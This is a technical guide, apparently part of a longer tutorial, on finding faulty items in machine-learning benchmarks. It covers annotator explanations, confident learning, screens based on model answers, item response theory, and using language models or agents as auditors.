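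Even when a second group of annotators splits the same way as the first, some of the labels may be mistakes. If 40 people in 100 misread a sentence, about 40 of the next 100 will misread it too.

### Asking annotators to explain

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, designed a procedure to separate mistakes from real variation:

1. Four trained annotators label each item. They may choose several labels and write a one-sentence explanation for each.
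2. At least a month later, the same four see all the explanations for an item, their own included, without names. For each one they judge whether it makes sense for its label.
3. A label counts as an error if nobody who chose it still approves the explanation they wrote for it.

The team applied this to 500 MNLI items from ChaosNLI. Counting each distinct label once per item, the annotators gave 878 labels, of which 129 (15%) turned out to be errors. Without those errors, the items still had an average of 1.5 labels each, so much of the disagreement remained after the annotators reconsidered their own labels.

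In one item, the text says that newspaper preprints might cost as little as 5 or 6 cents apiece, and the statement to be judged against it is that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator chose contradiction because the text says cents, but later rejected that explanation, which makes the label an error under the team's rule. Two of the other three annotators found the explanation sensible, so a majority vote among them would have kept the label. The procedure catches mistakes that annotators recognise once they see other explanations, but it can't catch a misreading that the annotator still believes.

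In one study, removing explanations that their own writers rejected raised agreement, measured with Krippendorff's alpha, from 0.35 to 0.50. Keeping only those that most of the other annotators approved raised it to 0.69. Part of that rise is automatic, because removing unpopular labels also removes disagreement.

The team also tested ways of predicting which labels were errors. One was to rank labels by their support from the other three annotators, who were trained and had judged the explanations. Of the 100 labels with the least support, 47 were errors. Ranking by the votes of ChaosNLI's hundred crowd workers, who only voted, found 35, and random picking would find about 15. But the two rounds took each annotator about 41 hours, or about 20 minutes of work per item across all the annotators.

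*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) reuses these two rounds to estimate how hard each item is separately from how the annotators differ. An earlier study, *Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023), included 12 items on which all five original annotators had agreed, to catch inattentive workers. The new annotators gave these items different labels too, and backed them with legitimate explanations, so unanimous agreement may not be enough to treat an item as known-good.

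### What to do with a disputed item

Deleting the items that annotators disagree on takes little work and leaves one key for each remaining question, but a strict rule can delete most of a dataset. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five people rated each reply, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the replies. Deletion also removes the items on which models differ most from the key. The models that Nie and colleagues tested got about 90% of the items with the highest human agreement right, but often less than 60% of those with the lowest. Deleting the low-agreement items is a loss if they are merely hard, but not if they are ambiguous.

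Narrowing the task description lets you keep the item. This works well when a fact is missing, such as a date or a country, and badly when the new rule overrides a natural reading, as in the Lewinsky sentence. Someone also has to recheck every answer key under the new rule. Writing the rules can take a long time too, and the ACE guidelines took more than a year.

Accepting several answers is fair to models but makes guessing easier. With an average of 1.5 acceptable labels out of three, as in VariErr, a random guess would score 50% instead of 33%.

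The last option is to score a model's probabilities against the distribution of human answers. A common measure is the Jensen-Shannon distance. It averages the two distributions, measures how far each is from that average, and combines the results into a number from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If 60 of 100 people read "This is the third time it has broken" as a refund request and a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.9, the distance is 0.30. *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses ChaosNLI to compare models with people this way.

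This needs many labels. Nie and colleagues collected 464,500 in about a month, paying up to 5 cents each, or up to roughly $23,000 in total. Fewer may be enough, since Aroyo and Welty found that the pattern of answers on their task stabilized at about 15 workers per sentence. The result also depends on who the annotators are. Munir and colleagues describe a study of posts by vulnerable people in Chicago, in which student annotators saw less aggression than members of the community did.

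Scoring against a distribution of human answers makes sense when the task is to predict how people read something. Natural language inference is such a task, because it is usually defined by what a person reading the text would typically infer. Scoring this way doesn't make sense for a maths problem, where the answer is still 240 even if 30 people in 100 say that Marin and Nancy eat 150 apples.

### Is human agreement a ceiling for models?

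Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, use simulations to argue that a model can agree with an annotator more often than two annotators agree with each other, contrary to a common claim. They note that real systems had already done so.

Suppose two annotators answer yes/no questions, each is right 80% of the time, and they err independently. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the questions. A perfect model would score higher than 68% because its score is limited by the accuracy of the answer key. It would score 80% if one annotator wrote the key and 89.6% if the key came from a majority vote of three such annotators.

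Comparing a model with the average of several people can make it look better than it is. In *SciFigQual-Bench* (2026), a model's ratings of scientific figures were within one point of the average human rating 93.4% of the time, while pairs of people came that close to each other only 71.5% of the time. An average is less noisy than one person's rating, so it is easier to match, and the paper warns against reading the gap as superhuman skill. *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026) allows a fairer comparison. Its model judge had a weighted kappa of 0.73 with the majority of four annotators, but 0.53 to 0.58 with each annotator individually. The annotators averaged 0.53 with each other, so the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed among themselves.

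*Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) argues that a model that scores higher than a reasonable simulation of a human may only have learned the noise in the dataset. The MNLI part of ChaosNLI may be an example. When scored against the original labels, the best model looked as good as a new crowd of a hundred people, since it matched 67% of the contested items and the crowd matched 66% of its sample. Against the crowd's majority labels, the crowd scored 86% and the best model 64%.

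Both sides can be right, depending on whether the annotators' errors are independent. If the annotators of the shop's 5,000 messages all count the 500 exchange requests as refunds, and each is independently right on eight in nine of the others, two annotators agree on 82% of the messages. A model that makes the same mistake about exchanges and no others agrees with each annotator on 90%. A model that is right about every message agrees with each annotator on only 80%, less than the annotators agree with each other, so ranking by agreement would put it below the model that is wrong about exchanges.

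## Finding suspect items from models' answers

Reading MMLU's 14,000 questions once, at five minutes each, would take one person about seven months of full-time work, and most of that time would be spent on sound questions. A screen is an automatic procedure that picks out the items most likely to be faulty, so that people read only those. The screens below use only the answer key and models' answers, so a person still has to judge whether each flagged item is faulty.

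A screen can be judged by its precision, the share of flagged items that are faulty, and its recall, the share of faulty items that it flags. Suppose 250 of the shop's 5,000 messages have wrong keys, and a screen flags 200 messages, of which 150 have wrong keys. Its precision is 150 / 200 = 75% and its recall is 150 / 250 = 60%. A reviewer with one free afternoon cares mostly about precision, but publishing a clean version of the dataset requires good recall as well.

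### Confident learning

Confident learning is an older method for datasets in which every item gets a label from the same fixed list, such as photos sorted by what they show. It works like this:

1. Train a classifier that gives every item a probability for each label. These probabilities have to be out-of-sample, meaning that the classifier did not train on the item, because otherwise it may simply have memorised the label. The usual way is to split the data into, say, five parts, train on four, predict the fifth, and rotate.
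2. Set a threshold for each label, equal to the average probability that the classifier gives that label on the items that carry it.
3. For each item, find the label whose probability reaches its threshold (the likeliest one, if there are several) and treat it as the true label. Count the items in a table of given labels against these estimated true labels.
4. Scale each row of the table up to the number of items that carry that label. The counts where the two labels differ estimate how many labels are wrong.
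5. Compute each item's margin, which is the probability of its given label minus the highest probability of any other label. Flag the estimated number of items, starting from the lowest margin.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.7 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no". The message "Can I exchange this for a larger size?" is labelled "yes", but the classifier gives "no" a probability of 0.92. That reaches the threshold for "no", so the message counts as a "yes" that should be a "no".

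| Given label | Estimated "yes" | Estimated "no" | Neither threshold reached | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 152 | 8 | 40 | 200 |
| no | 30 | 570 | 200 | 800 |

Scaling the 160 usable "yes" messages up to 200 raises the 8 to 10, and scaling the 600 usable "no" messages up to 800 raises the 30 to 40. The estimate is therefore 50 wrong labels, so the shop reads the 50 messages with the lowest margins. The exchange message has a margin of 0.08 − 0.92 = −0.84, so it will be among the first the shop reads.

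Each label has its own threshold because classifiers are more confident about some labels than others. This classifier rarely gives "yes" a score far above 0.7, even when the message is a refund request. A score of 0.75 for "yes" on a message labelled "no" is therefore a strong sign of an error, and a single cut-off of 0.9 would miss it.

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) tested the method on ten widely used datasets. They showed each flagged item to five crowd workers, who said whether it matched the given label, the label the classifier predicted, both or neither. They counted an item as an error if fewer than three workers accepted the given label.

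| Dataset | Flags checked | Confirmed | Precision | Errors in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 15% | 0.15% |
| Caltech-256 (photos) | 2,360 | 458 | 19% | 1.54% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photos) | 275 | 54 | 20% | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 2,235 | 585 | 26% | 5.85% |
| ImageNet (photos) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 54% | 5.83% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 55% | 2.90% |
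| Amazon Reviews | 1,000 | 732 | 73% | 3.90% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 75% | 10.12% |
| 20news (newsgroup posts) | 93 | 82 | 88% | 1.09% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 90% | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, and the error rate was 3.3%. That rate is a minimum, because nobody checked the items that the method passed. (QuickDraw and Amazon Reviews had too many flags to check, so their error rates are scaled up from a random sample of flags.)

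The confirmed errors include items on which the workers reached no majority. Of the 2,916 confirmed errors in ImageNet, 1,428 had a replacement label that most workers accepted instead of the original. In another 597 the photo matched both labels, in 293 it matched neither, and in 598 there was no majority. In IMDB, where a review is labeled either positive or negative, 552 of the 725 confirmed errors had no majority, so those items are better described as ambiguous than as mislabeled.

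The false alarms tended to be strange but correct examples. The classifier rejected the label "airplane" for a photo of the runway taken from inside a cockpit.

The test could not measure recall, but a later relabelling of ImageNet gives a rough idea of it. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used labels that people had written from scratch for all 50,000 validation images and found that 11.1% of the original labels were wrong. The errors confirmed in 2021 are therefore at most about half of the total.

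The classifier will miss some wrong labels because it learns from the same labels it is supposed to check. If every annotator labels exchange requests as refunds, the classifier will learn that exchanges are refunds, give "yes" a high probability on all of them, and flag none. Northcutt and his co-authors found that larger models pick up such systematic errors more than smaller ones do.

Confident learning is also a poor fit for most language model benchmarks. It needs labels that mean the same thing on every item, but nearly every GSM8K problem has its own answer, and the letter B in a multiple-choice test stands for something different on each question. The other screens need only a record of which models matched the answer key or what each model answered.

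### Reading every item that some model misses

To build their platinum benchmarks, Vendrow and colleagues gave each question to several leading models and read every question where at least one model's answer differed from the answer key. They reasoned that good models will often disagree with the key when it is wrong, and will disagree with each other when a question is badly written, so at least one of them won't match the key.

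The number of items to review grows quickly with the number of models. If ten models each miss 5% of the sound items and err independently, about 40% of the sound items (1 − 0.95¹⁰) will have at least one wrong answer. Real models make many of the same mistakes, so the true share is lower. On a hard benchmark, though, the method would still flag nearly every item. It suits old, easy benchmarks like those that Vendrow and colleagues revised, where the best models rarely fail.

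Reviewing only the items where some model disagrees with the key misses any faulty item on which every model agrees with it. Suppose the key for "This is the third time it has broken" is "no" and every model answers "no". The item is still ambiguous, but nobody will review it. A wrong key can also go unnoticed if all the models have seen it in their training data. In GSM8K, the platinum revision had marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid, and an expert working with Truong and colleagues later found 16 more. Some of the 16 may be scoring faults, which the platinum team was not looking for.

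A team with less time can read only the items that nearly every model misses. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) did this for statistics exams with 73 multiple-choice questions in total. If at most one model had answered a question correctly, the team compared the question with the original exam paper. They found two wrong keys, both in a high-school exam. One key listed three sampling methods in the wrong order. The other questions with very low scores were hard, depended on a picture, or referred to another question that the models could not see.

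To measure the downside of this restriction, Guo ran 66 image classifiers on ImageNet and counted how many of the images they misclassified were mislabelled according to the later relabelling.

| Rule | Images flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier (ResNet-50) misses the image | 25% | 28% | 63% |
| All 66 classifiers miss it | 3.8% | 61% | 21% |

Recall can be calculated from the share of images flagged and the precision, both of which Guo reports. If 25% of the images are flagged and 28% of those have a wrong label, the flagged errors are 7% of all images. Since 11.1% of all images have a wrong label, recall is 7 / 11.1 = 63%. Using 66 classifiers instead of one doubles the precision but misses two thirds of the errors that the single classifier caught. Ranking the images by the classifiers' average probability for the given label did about as well as the strict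 rule, with a precision of 58% when the same number of images was flagged.

Many recent benchmarks, such as Humanity's Last Exam, keep only the questions that current models fail, which are in effect the items this screen would flag. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that one model misclassified in each of 324 zoomed crops, and Guo found that 32% of its images from ImageNet have no correct label among the accepted answers.

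### Unanimous dissent from the key

A question that every model gets wrong may just be hard, but it is much more suspicious if they all give the same answer. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the 160 questions in MMLU-Pro that all of 37 models missed. Most of the keys were correct. But on seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same one of the nine options marked wrong, and on six of those seven, either the key was wrong or more than one option was right. If the models had been guessing, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular of those nine options.

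The clearest test of this rule so far is a December 2026 preprint by Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder. According to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026), they ran twelve models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all twelve models gave the same answer and it differed from the key. Yue and Vance could determine whether the key was correct for 63 of these, and it was wrong in all 63. The models' answer was right in 61. Of the other two questions, one had no fully correct option, and on the other the experts preferred a different option.

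One question asks what happens to American net exports and GDP when someone imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All twelve models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, which is the textbook answer, because the purchase is added to GDP as spending and subtracted as an import.

Even if all six unresolved keys turn out to be right, the rule has a precision of 63 / 69 = 91%. Its recall is much lower, at 40%. The questions included 85 whose keys Gema and colleagues had already corrected in MMLU-Redux, and the twelve models were unanimous against the original key on only 34 of them.

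Flagging an item only when all twelve models agree on an answer other than the key can miss many wrong keys. Suppose each model picks the right answer to a question with a wrong key 93% of the time, independently of the others. All twelve will do so only 0.93¹² = 42% of the time. A single model can hide the error by making a mistake or by having memorised the key. Requiring only ten or eleven of the twelve to agree would catch more wrong keys, but it would also raise more false alarms.

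A looser version of the rule did worse on medical questions. In *From Small to Large* (2026), all twelve models missed 107 questions from four medical benchmarks, and on 94 of these at least eight models gave the same answer. An audit judged 59 of the 94 (63%) to be faulty. The auditors were also language models, and the second was told to defend the published key, so the figure could be too high or too low. On 45 of the 59, the second auditor's answer matched the one those models shared.

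The models need to answer separately, because their unanimous disagreement with the answer key is much weaker evidence that the key is wrong if they have discussed the question first. *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (2026) measured what happens when several copies of a model discuss a medical question before voting. With Qwen3-32B, discussion raised the share of unanimous votes from 67.6% to 94.2%, and the share of questions on which the vote was unanimous and wrong from 14.8% to 27.0%.

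Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs*, leave out of the vote any answer that a program can't read, for example because the model wrote a paragraph and never named an option. An earlier version of their program replaced these answers with the one in the key, so the models appeared to agree with the key. That bug cut the number of questions on which every counted answer disagreed with the key from 134 to 12.

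### When weak models pass and strong models fail

A wrong answer key lowers strong models' scores more than weak models', because a strong model that finds the right answer is marked wrong, while a weak model sometimes gives the keyed answer by mistake. An item that weak models pass and strong models fail is therefore suspect, even if the models don't all agree.

Suppose five models have overall scores of 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90, and only the two weakest pass one item. The correlation between passing the item and the overall score measures how closely results on the item match results on the rest of the test.

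| Model's score | Distance from the mean (70) | Mark on the item | Distance from the mean (0.4) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | −20 | 1 | 0.6 | −12 |
| 60 | −10 | 1 | 0.6 | −6 |
| 70 | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 80 | 10 | 0 | −0.4 | −4 |
| 90 | 20 | 0 | −0.4 | −8 |

The products add up to −30. The squared distances add up to 1,000 for the scores and 1.2 for the marks. The correlation is −30 / √(1,000 × 1.2) = −0.87. If only the two strongest models had passed, the correlation would have been +0.87, as expected for a hard but sound item.

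Five models are far too few for a reliable check. If two of the five pass an item by pure luck, there is a one in ten chance that they are the two weakest, because there are ten ways to choose two models from five. On a benchmark with 1,000 such items, that alone would produce about 100 false alarms. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark for materials research, computed these correlations with six models for the 177 problems on which the models' scores differed. The correlation was positive for 73% of the problems, with a median of 0.36. Six models are too few to conclude that the other 27% have wrong answer keys.

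It is also better to leave the item out of the overall score, because otherwise the item is partly correlated with itself. This makes no visible difference on a test with thousands of items, but it can hide a fault on a test with thirty.

Truong and colleagues worked out when a negative correlation should count as a warning. Benchmarks usually report one average score per model. If that average captures all the information the benchmark gives about a model, a model's chance of passing an item depends only on its ability and the item's difficulty, and a more able model has a better chance on every item. So every item should correlate positively with the total score, and no two items should be negatively correlated. An item that breaks these rules is faulty or measures something different from the others.

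They tested three such statistics on GSM8K, using the answers of 90 models from a public leaderboard. Each statistic ranked more of the known faults near the top of its list than two simpler rules did. Further down the list, recall levelled off because each statistic missed faults that the others found. For expert review, they ranked items by their average tetrachoric correlation with all the other items. This correlation is calculated by assuming that passing or failing an item depends on a hidden continuous skill, then estimating how strongly the skills for two items are correlated.

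Experts then read the 50 most suspicious items in each of nine benchmarks. Precision, the share of these items that they confirmed were faulty, was at most 84% (42 of 50). On GSM8K, precision rose with the number of models and with the number of organisations that had made them. Truong and colleagues recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations. Few benchmark builders will want to run that many models themselves, but the answers are often already available. Once the answers were collected, the calculation took about a minute for a benchmark of 1,000 questions.

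These statistics see only the marks, so they also pick up scoring faults on items whose keys are correct.

Models' answers can also flag items with problems other than a wrong label. AIR-Bench tests whether models refuse harmful requests, and one of its prompts asks, in heavy slang, for a graphic novel character who is a scheming "South Asian bird tech entrepreneur". Models that don't know "bird" can mean a woman write a harmless story about a bird, so they do better on the item than models that understand the request. Their higher scores aren't evidence that they are safer. Truong and colleagues class the item as ambiguous.

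An item can also correlate negatively because it tests a different skill. If the shop added ten messages in Welsh, a small model trained mostly on Welsh might answer them correctly while larger models failed, and all ten would look suspicious even though their answer keys are right.

### Item response theory

Item response theory, which test designers developed for school and aptitude tests, replaces the single correlation with a curve for each item. The curve gives the probability that a test-taker passes the item, depending on ability. In its four-parameter form it is

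probability of passing = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (ability − b))

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The difficulty b is the ability at which the curve is halfway up. The discrimination a sets how steep the curve is. The floor c is roughly the chance of matching the key by guessing, and the ceiling d is the probability that an extremely able test-taker passes.

A sound item should have d close to 1. If the key is wrong, d should be close to 0, because better models more reliably give the right answer, which the key marks as wrong. The two curves below have a = 2, b = 0 and c = 0.25, where an ability of 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average.

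| Ability | Chance of passing, ceiling 1 | Chance of passing, ceiling 0 |
|---|---|---|
| −2 | 26% | 25% |
| −1 | 34% | 22% |
| 0 | 62.5% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 91% | 3% |
| 2 | 99% | under 1% |

Suppose the five models in the earlier example have these five abilities. The probability that the two weakest pass and the other three fail is 0.26 × 0.34 × 0.375 × 0.09 × 0.013 = 0.00004 on the sound curve. On the other curve it is 0.25 × 0.22 × 0.875 × 0.97 × 0.995 = 0.046, more than 1,000 times as high. So the marks fit a wrong key far better than a sound item.

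Land and Bikel use this comparison to screen items. They collected answers from 114 models to 20,986 items in seven benchmarks. They estimated the models' abilities from the items that agreed with the overall ranking, so that bad items would not distort the scale. Then, for each item, they fitted one curve with the ceiling forced to 1 and another with the ceiling forced to 0, and compared how well each matched the marks. An item is suspect if the curve with ceiling 0 fits better, and suspect items are ranked by the size of the difference.

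Their first idea was to fit the ceiling freely and flag the items where it came out low. This would have been simpler, but the free fit sometimes settles on a poor solution. It gave one mislabelled item a ceiling of 0.73, which looks only slightly odd, even though a curve with ceiling 0 fitted that item better than one with ceiling 1.

The comparison flagged 874 items. Among the top 200, leaving out ambiguous items, 95% had a wrong key. Across all 874, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. That is about 710 faulty items among those flagged and about 550 among the 18,000 or so that were not, which implies that the comparison caught a little over half of the faulty items.

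The main weakness of this test is that the judgements of which items were faulty came from GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, which was given arguments by strong models for and against each key. Land and Bikel checked the most suspicious items by hand and found these judgements mostly reliable, though GPT-5.4 sometimes upheld a key that should have counted as ambiguous. GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. Leaving it out barely changed the ranking, but the other strong models may well make the same mistakes, so part of the 95% may reflect agreement between strong models.

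Land and Bikel also tried a much simpler rule, which did nearly as well. They ranked items by how many of the ten most able models disagreed with the key, and 91.5% of the top 200 had a wrong key. When they counted all models equally, the figure was 73.5%. Most of the benefit seems to come from using the strongest models' answers, and the curves add a few more percentage points.

The curves also need many models. Land and Bikel repeated the test with smaller panels and measured precision in the top 100.

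| Models | Item response theory | Misses by the ten strongest |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 98% | 89% |
| 57 | 97% | 88% |
| 29 | 90% | 86% |
| 15 | 85% | 85% |
| 7 | 71% | 75% |

With 15 models or fewer, counting the strong models' misses is just as good and far easier to explain. (With seven models, the "ten strongest" are all of them.)

Items on which every model gives the same answer have to be handled separately. If no model passes an item, the marks don't vary, so there is no correlation to compute. Land and Bikel dropped such items before fitting any curves, then read by hand the 27 items that every model except the dedicated reward models had missed.

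### Models make the same mistakes

All of these screens count each model's answer as a separate piece of evidence, but if the models learned from the same texts, their answers are closer to one piece of evidence repeated.

Degtiarev and colleagues tested three models on MMStar, a set of 1,500 multiple-choice questions about images. When two of the models both disagreed with the key, they chose the same option 64 to 74% of the time. When the researchers shuffled the answers so that each pair came from different questions, the figure was 26 to 27%. For this reason, the researchers call the 134 questions with unanimous dissent "candidates" and make no claim about how many keys are wrong.

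The 64 to 74% figure somewhat overstates how often models make the same mistake. When a key is wrong, two good models will both give the right answer and count as sharing an error. Only a review of the questions can separate real shared errors from the wrong keys that the screen is meant to find.

The same caution applies to medical questions, where the numbers look worse. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) measured how often eight answers to a question, apparently all from one model, agreed with each other but not with the key. The eight agreed on 59% of MedQA questions, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers differed from the key. That share was 17.7% on the medical questions in MMLU-Pro, 22.3% on MedMCQA, and 79.0% on MedXpertQA, a much harder set.

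On 1,000 MedQA questions, that gives 590 unanimous answers, 79 of which contradict the key. If 30 of the 1,000 keys are wrong and all 30 are among those 79, only 38% of the flagged questions have wrong keys. Yue and Vance's rule did far better on MMLU, probably because their twelve models were stronger and came from three companies, and because most MMLU questions are easy for such models. When questions are near the limit of what models can do, unanimous disagreement with the key mostly means that the question is hard.

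Asking the models to reconsider doesn't help much. In the same study, telling the model to argue against its consensus changed none of the 746 unanimous answers tested.

Item response theory has this problem too, because it depends on strong models being right more often than weak ones. If weak models guess and strong models all choose the same tempting wrong option, the marks look the same as if the key were wrong. This probably happened with most of the GPQA Diamond questions that Land and Bikel flagged. GPQA's wrong options were written to be convincing, so a screen based on models' answers should work worst there.

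A model can also agree with a wrong key because it has been exposed to the benchmark. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, which scores other models' replies, agreed with the key on 78% of the preference items that Land and Bikel's screen had flagged, while similar models agreed on 38%. It may have been trained on the benchmarks' own data, or its developers may have tuned it to them, but Land and Bikel can't tell which. If a vote flags only the items where every model disagrees with the key, including such a model would make it miss many of the items that a reviewer wants to find.

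So ten versions of one company's model should not count as ten votes in the panel. Land and Bikel left out any model whose pattern of right and wrong answers was too close to another model's.

### Precision and recall of the screens

| Screen | Tested on | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident learning | ten datasets | 51% on average | about half at best, on ImageNet |
| At least one model misses the key | GSM8K | not reported | 88 of 104 faults known so far |
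| All 66 classifiers miss the key | ImageNet | 61% | 21% |
| All 12 models give the same other answer | MMLU | 91% or more | 40% |
| Item correlations, top 50 | nine benchmarks | up to 84% | not reported |
| Item response theory, all flags | seven benchmarks | 81% | a little over half |

The rows are not strictly comparable. Crowd workers judged which items were faulty in the first row, and GPT-5.4 did in the last. The 40% recall for unanimous dissent covers only wrong answer keys, while the last row also counts ambiguous items, which are harder to catch because models disagree with each other on them.

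Even so, unanimous dissent looks like the best place to start. It needs only a dozen models and no statistics, and a reviewer who opens a flagged item will usually find a fault, at least in subjects that models have mastered. The items that most of the strongest models miss come next, and item response theory can rank them better if a public leaderboard has published the answers of 60 or more models. Reading every item that any model misses catches the most faults, and makes sense when the benchmark is small or the models are nearly perfect on it.

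A key should not be changed on the strength of a flag alone. Of the 63 MMLU keys that turned out to be wrong, two should not have been replaced with the models' answer. A screen's recall can be measured only if someone has also looked for faults without using the screen. Yue and Vance could report that their rule misses 60% of wrong keys because Gema and colleagues' fourteen experts had already read the questions one by one.

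## Language models as reviewers of items

A language model that reads an item can write down what it thinks is wrong with it, whereas a screen based on models' answers flags the item without giving a reason. Checking a stated fault is usually quicker than finding one from scratch. A model can also catch faults that people miss. For example, an AI-assisted review of FrontierMath in May 2026 found errors, most of which human reviewers had let through. But a model can argue just as fluently for a fault that doesn't exist.

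### The procedure

Showing a model an item with its key and asking "Is this correct?" repeats the mistake of showing a human reviewer the key first. A more careful procedure has six steps:

1. Mix the suspect items with a random sample of other items, shuffle them, and remove any sign of which are which.
2. Give the model the task description and the input without the key. It answers, and lists any other answer it could defend.
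3. Show it the key. It rates the key as correct, correct but with an equally good alternative, ambiguous, wrong or outdated, and gives a reason.
4. Give each flagged item to a second model, with instructions to defend the key.
5. Keep the flag only if the second model also ends up rejecting the key.
6. Send the remaining flags to people.

The suspected items are shuffled with random ones because a model may be more likely to report a fault in an item if its input reveals that the item is under suspicion. The random items also show how often the model flags items that nobody suspected.

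Hiding the answer key from a language model prevents the key from anchoring the model's answer, but only if the prompt leaves the key out entirely. The model processes the whole prompt before it writes its first word, so telling it to answer first doesn't help if the key appears later in the same prompt.

The second model removes unwarranted flags. Suppose one of the shop's messages is "Please reverse the charge on my card", with the key "yes". The first model might flag it because the customer never mentions a refund. The second can reply that reversing a charge is a refund, and the flag is removed. "Can I exchange this for a larger size?" is also keyed "yes", but the second model could defend that key only by stretching the meaning of "refund". To prevent this, it should argue only from the task description as written.

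Two models can be wrong in the same way, so people make the final decision and need something concrete to check. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) proposes a workflow for command-line tasks in which maintainers get a report on each task with the type of defect, the evidence and, where possible, a suggested repair.

None of this will reveal a scorer that rejects correct answers. To catch such faults, Truong and colleagues also showed their reviewer, OpenAI's o1, several models' answers to each question. They report 98% precision on the first 100 GSM8K questions. But only about 30 of those questions were invalid, so a single false flag would lower precision to below 97%, and the 98% is probably the share of all 100 verdicts that were right. Seeing other models' answers could also sway the reviewer, so it is safer to show them only after it has rated the answer key.

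### Relabelling with an ensemble

When every item takes a label from the same short list, the models don't need to see the answer key. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2025) tested this on four datasets with labels for whether a text is factually consistent with its source, and on SummEval, in which people rated summaries from 1 to 5.

*Are LLMs Better than Reported?* uses several models, each with several differently worded prompts, to give a probability for every possible label of an example, and then averages the probabilities. Suppose a dataset labels a summary "consistent", but three models with two prompts each give "inconsistent" probabilities from 0.90 to 0.99, with an average of 0.95. If the threshold is 0.9, the example goes to an expert. For ratings on a five-point scale, an example goes to an expert only if the ensemble's rating differs from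 the original by more than one point. The more confident the ensemble was when it contradicted a label, the more likely the label was to be wrong.

Unlike the classifier in confident learning, the ensemble doesn't train on the labels under review, so it can catch the annotators' systematic mistakes. It only chooses a label, so it can't flag an example as ambiguous or lacking information.

The study also compared experts, crowd workers and models on agreement, label quality and efficiency, and found strengths and limitations in each. Correcting the labels substantially raised the models' measured performance, which means many of their apparent mistakes were label errors in the datasets.

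### The medical audit

*From Small to Large* followed most of the six steps in its audit of medical exam questions. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model, reviewed 612 questions in shuffled order, without information about why each question was included or how other models had answered it. A second model then argued for the answer key on every flagged question.

| Questions | Number | First flags | Flags that stood | Wrong or outdated key | Equally good alternative | Ambiguous or flawed |
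|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four leading models disagree | 445 | 68 | 60 | 6 | 15 | 39 |
| All twelve models miss | 107 | 68 | 65 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| Random sample of those all twelve solve | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Of the 136 first flags, 125 (92%) stood. No clinician checked the flags, so this figure isn't the audit's precision. Only 25 of the 125 are claims that the key is plainly wrong or outdated. The other 100 are claims that the question has a second good answer or is badly posed, which are harder to verify.

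The auditor flagged none of the 60 control questions, which is some reassurance. If it wrongly flagged 5% of such questions, it would have had less than a 5% chance of flagging none of the 60. But even the weakest of the twelve models agreed with the key on every control question, so a stronger model would be expected to agree too. False alarms are more likely on hard but sound questions, and the audit had no hard questions with keys known to be right. The auditor also seems to have been able to see the key while choosing its own answer.

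### Agents that audit whole benchmarks

In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026) applied model review on a much larger scale. Their system, Auto Benchmark Audit, has two agents (language models that can use tools). The first downloads a benchmark and arranges the files for each task in a standard form. The second opens the files and looks for faults in the instructions, the environment where the task runs, and the evaluation, including the key. For each fault, it must cite the file, explain why the fault matters and suggest a repair.

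The auditor must not mistake a hard task for an unclear one. Under its rubric, it imagines giving only the prompt to five experienced developers in the field. If most of them would understand what counts as success, the task is sound, however difficult it is. A gap is a minor fault if an expert could fill it with some effort, and a major one if no expert could.

The system audited 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks using Claude Opus 4.7. It reported a major fault in 25.7% of them and only minor faults in another 15.1%. The share with a major fault was lowest in mathematics (13.2%) and highest in safety and alignment (42.2%).

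These are shares of flagged tasks, and some of the flags are wrong. People checked 56 of the major findings, all from twelve well-known benchmarks, and fully confirmed 41, a precision of 73% (95% interval about 60 to 83%). Counting findings that were partly right raises the precision to 91%. Of 30 minor findings, 63% were fully confirmed and 83% were at least partly right.

The agent's findings can be roughly compared with people's estimates for two of the well-known benchmarks. It found major faults in 5 of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions, while Recchia and colleagues' validators had set aside seven. In Humanity's Last Exam, it found major faults in 137 of 500 questions, or 27%. This is higher than the organisers' estimate that experts disagree with the key on 15 to 18% of questions, and close to FutureHouse's 29% for chemistry and biology.

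The agent reported major faults in 115 of 116 tasks in PrefCleanBench and 197 of 200 in BenchmarkCards, both lesser-known benchmarks. When an auditor reports faults in nearly every task, either the tasks all share one fault or the auditor has misunderstood the benchmark. A person could find out which by reading five of the tasks, and should do so before counting 197 separate faults.

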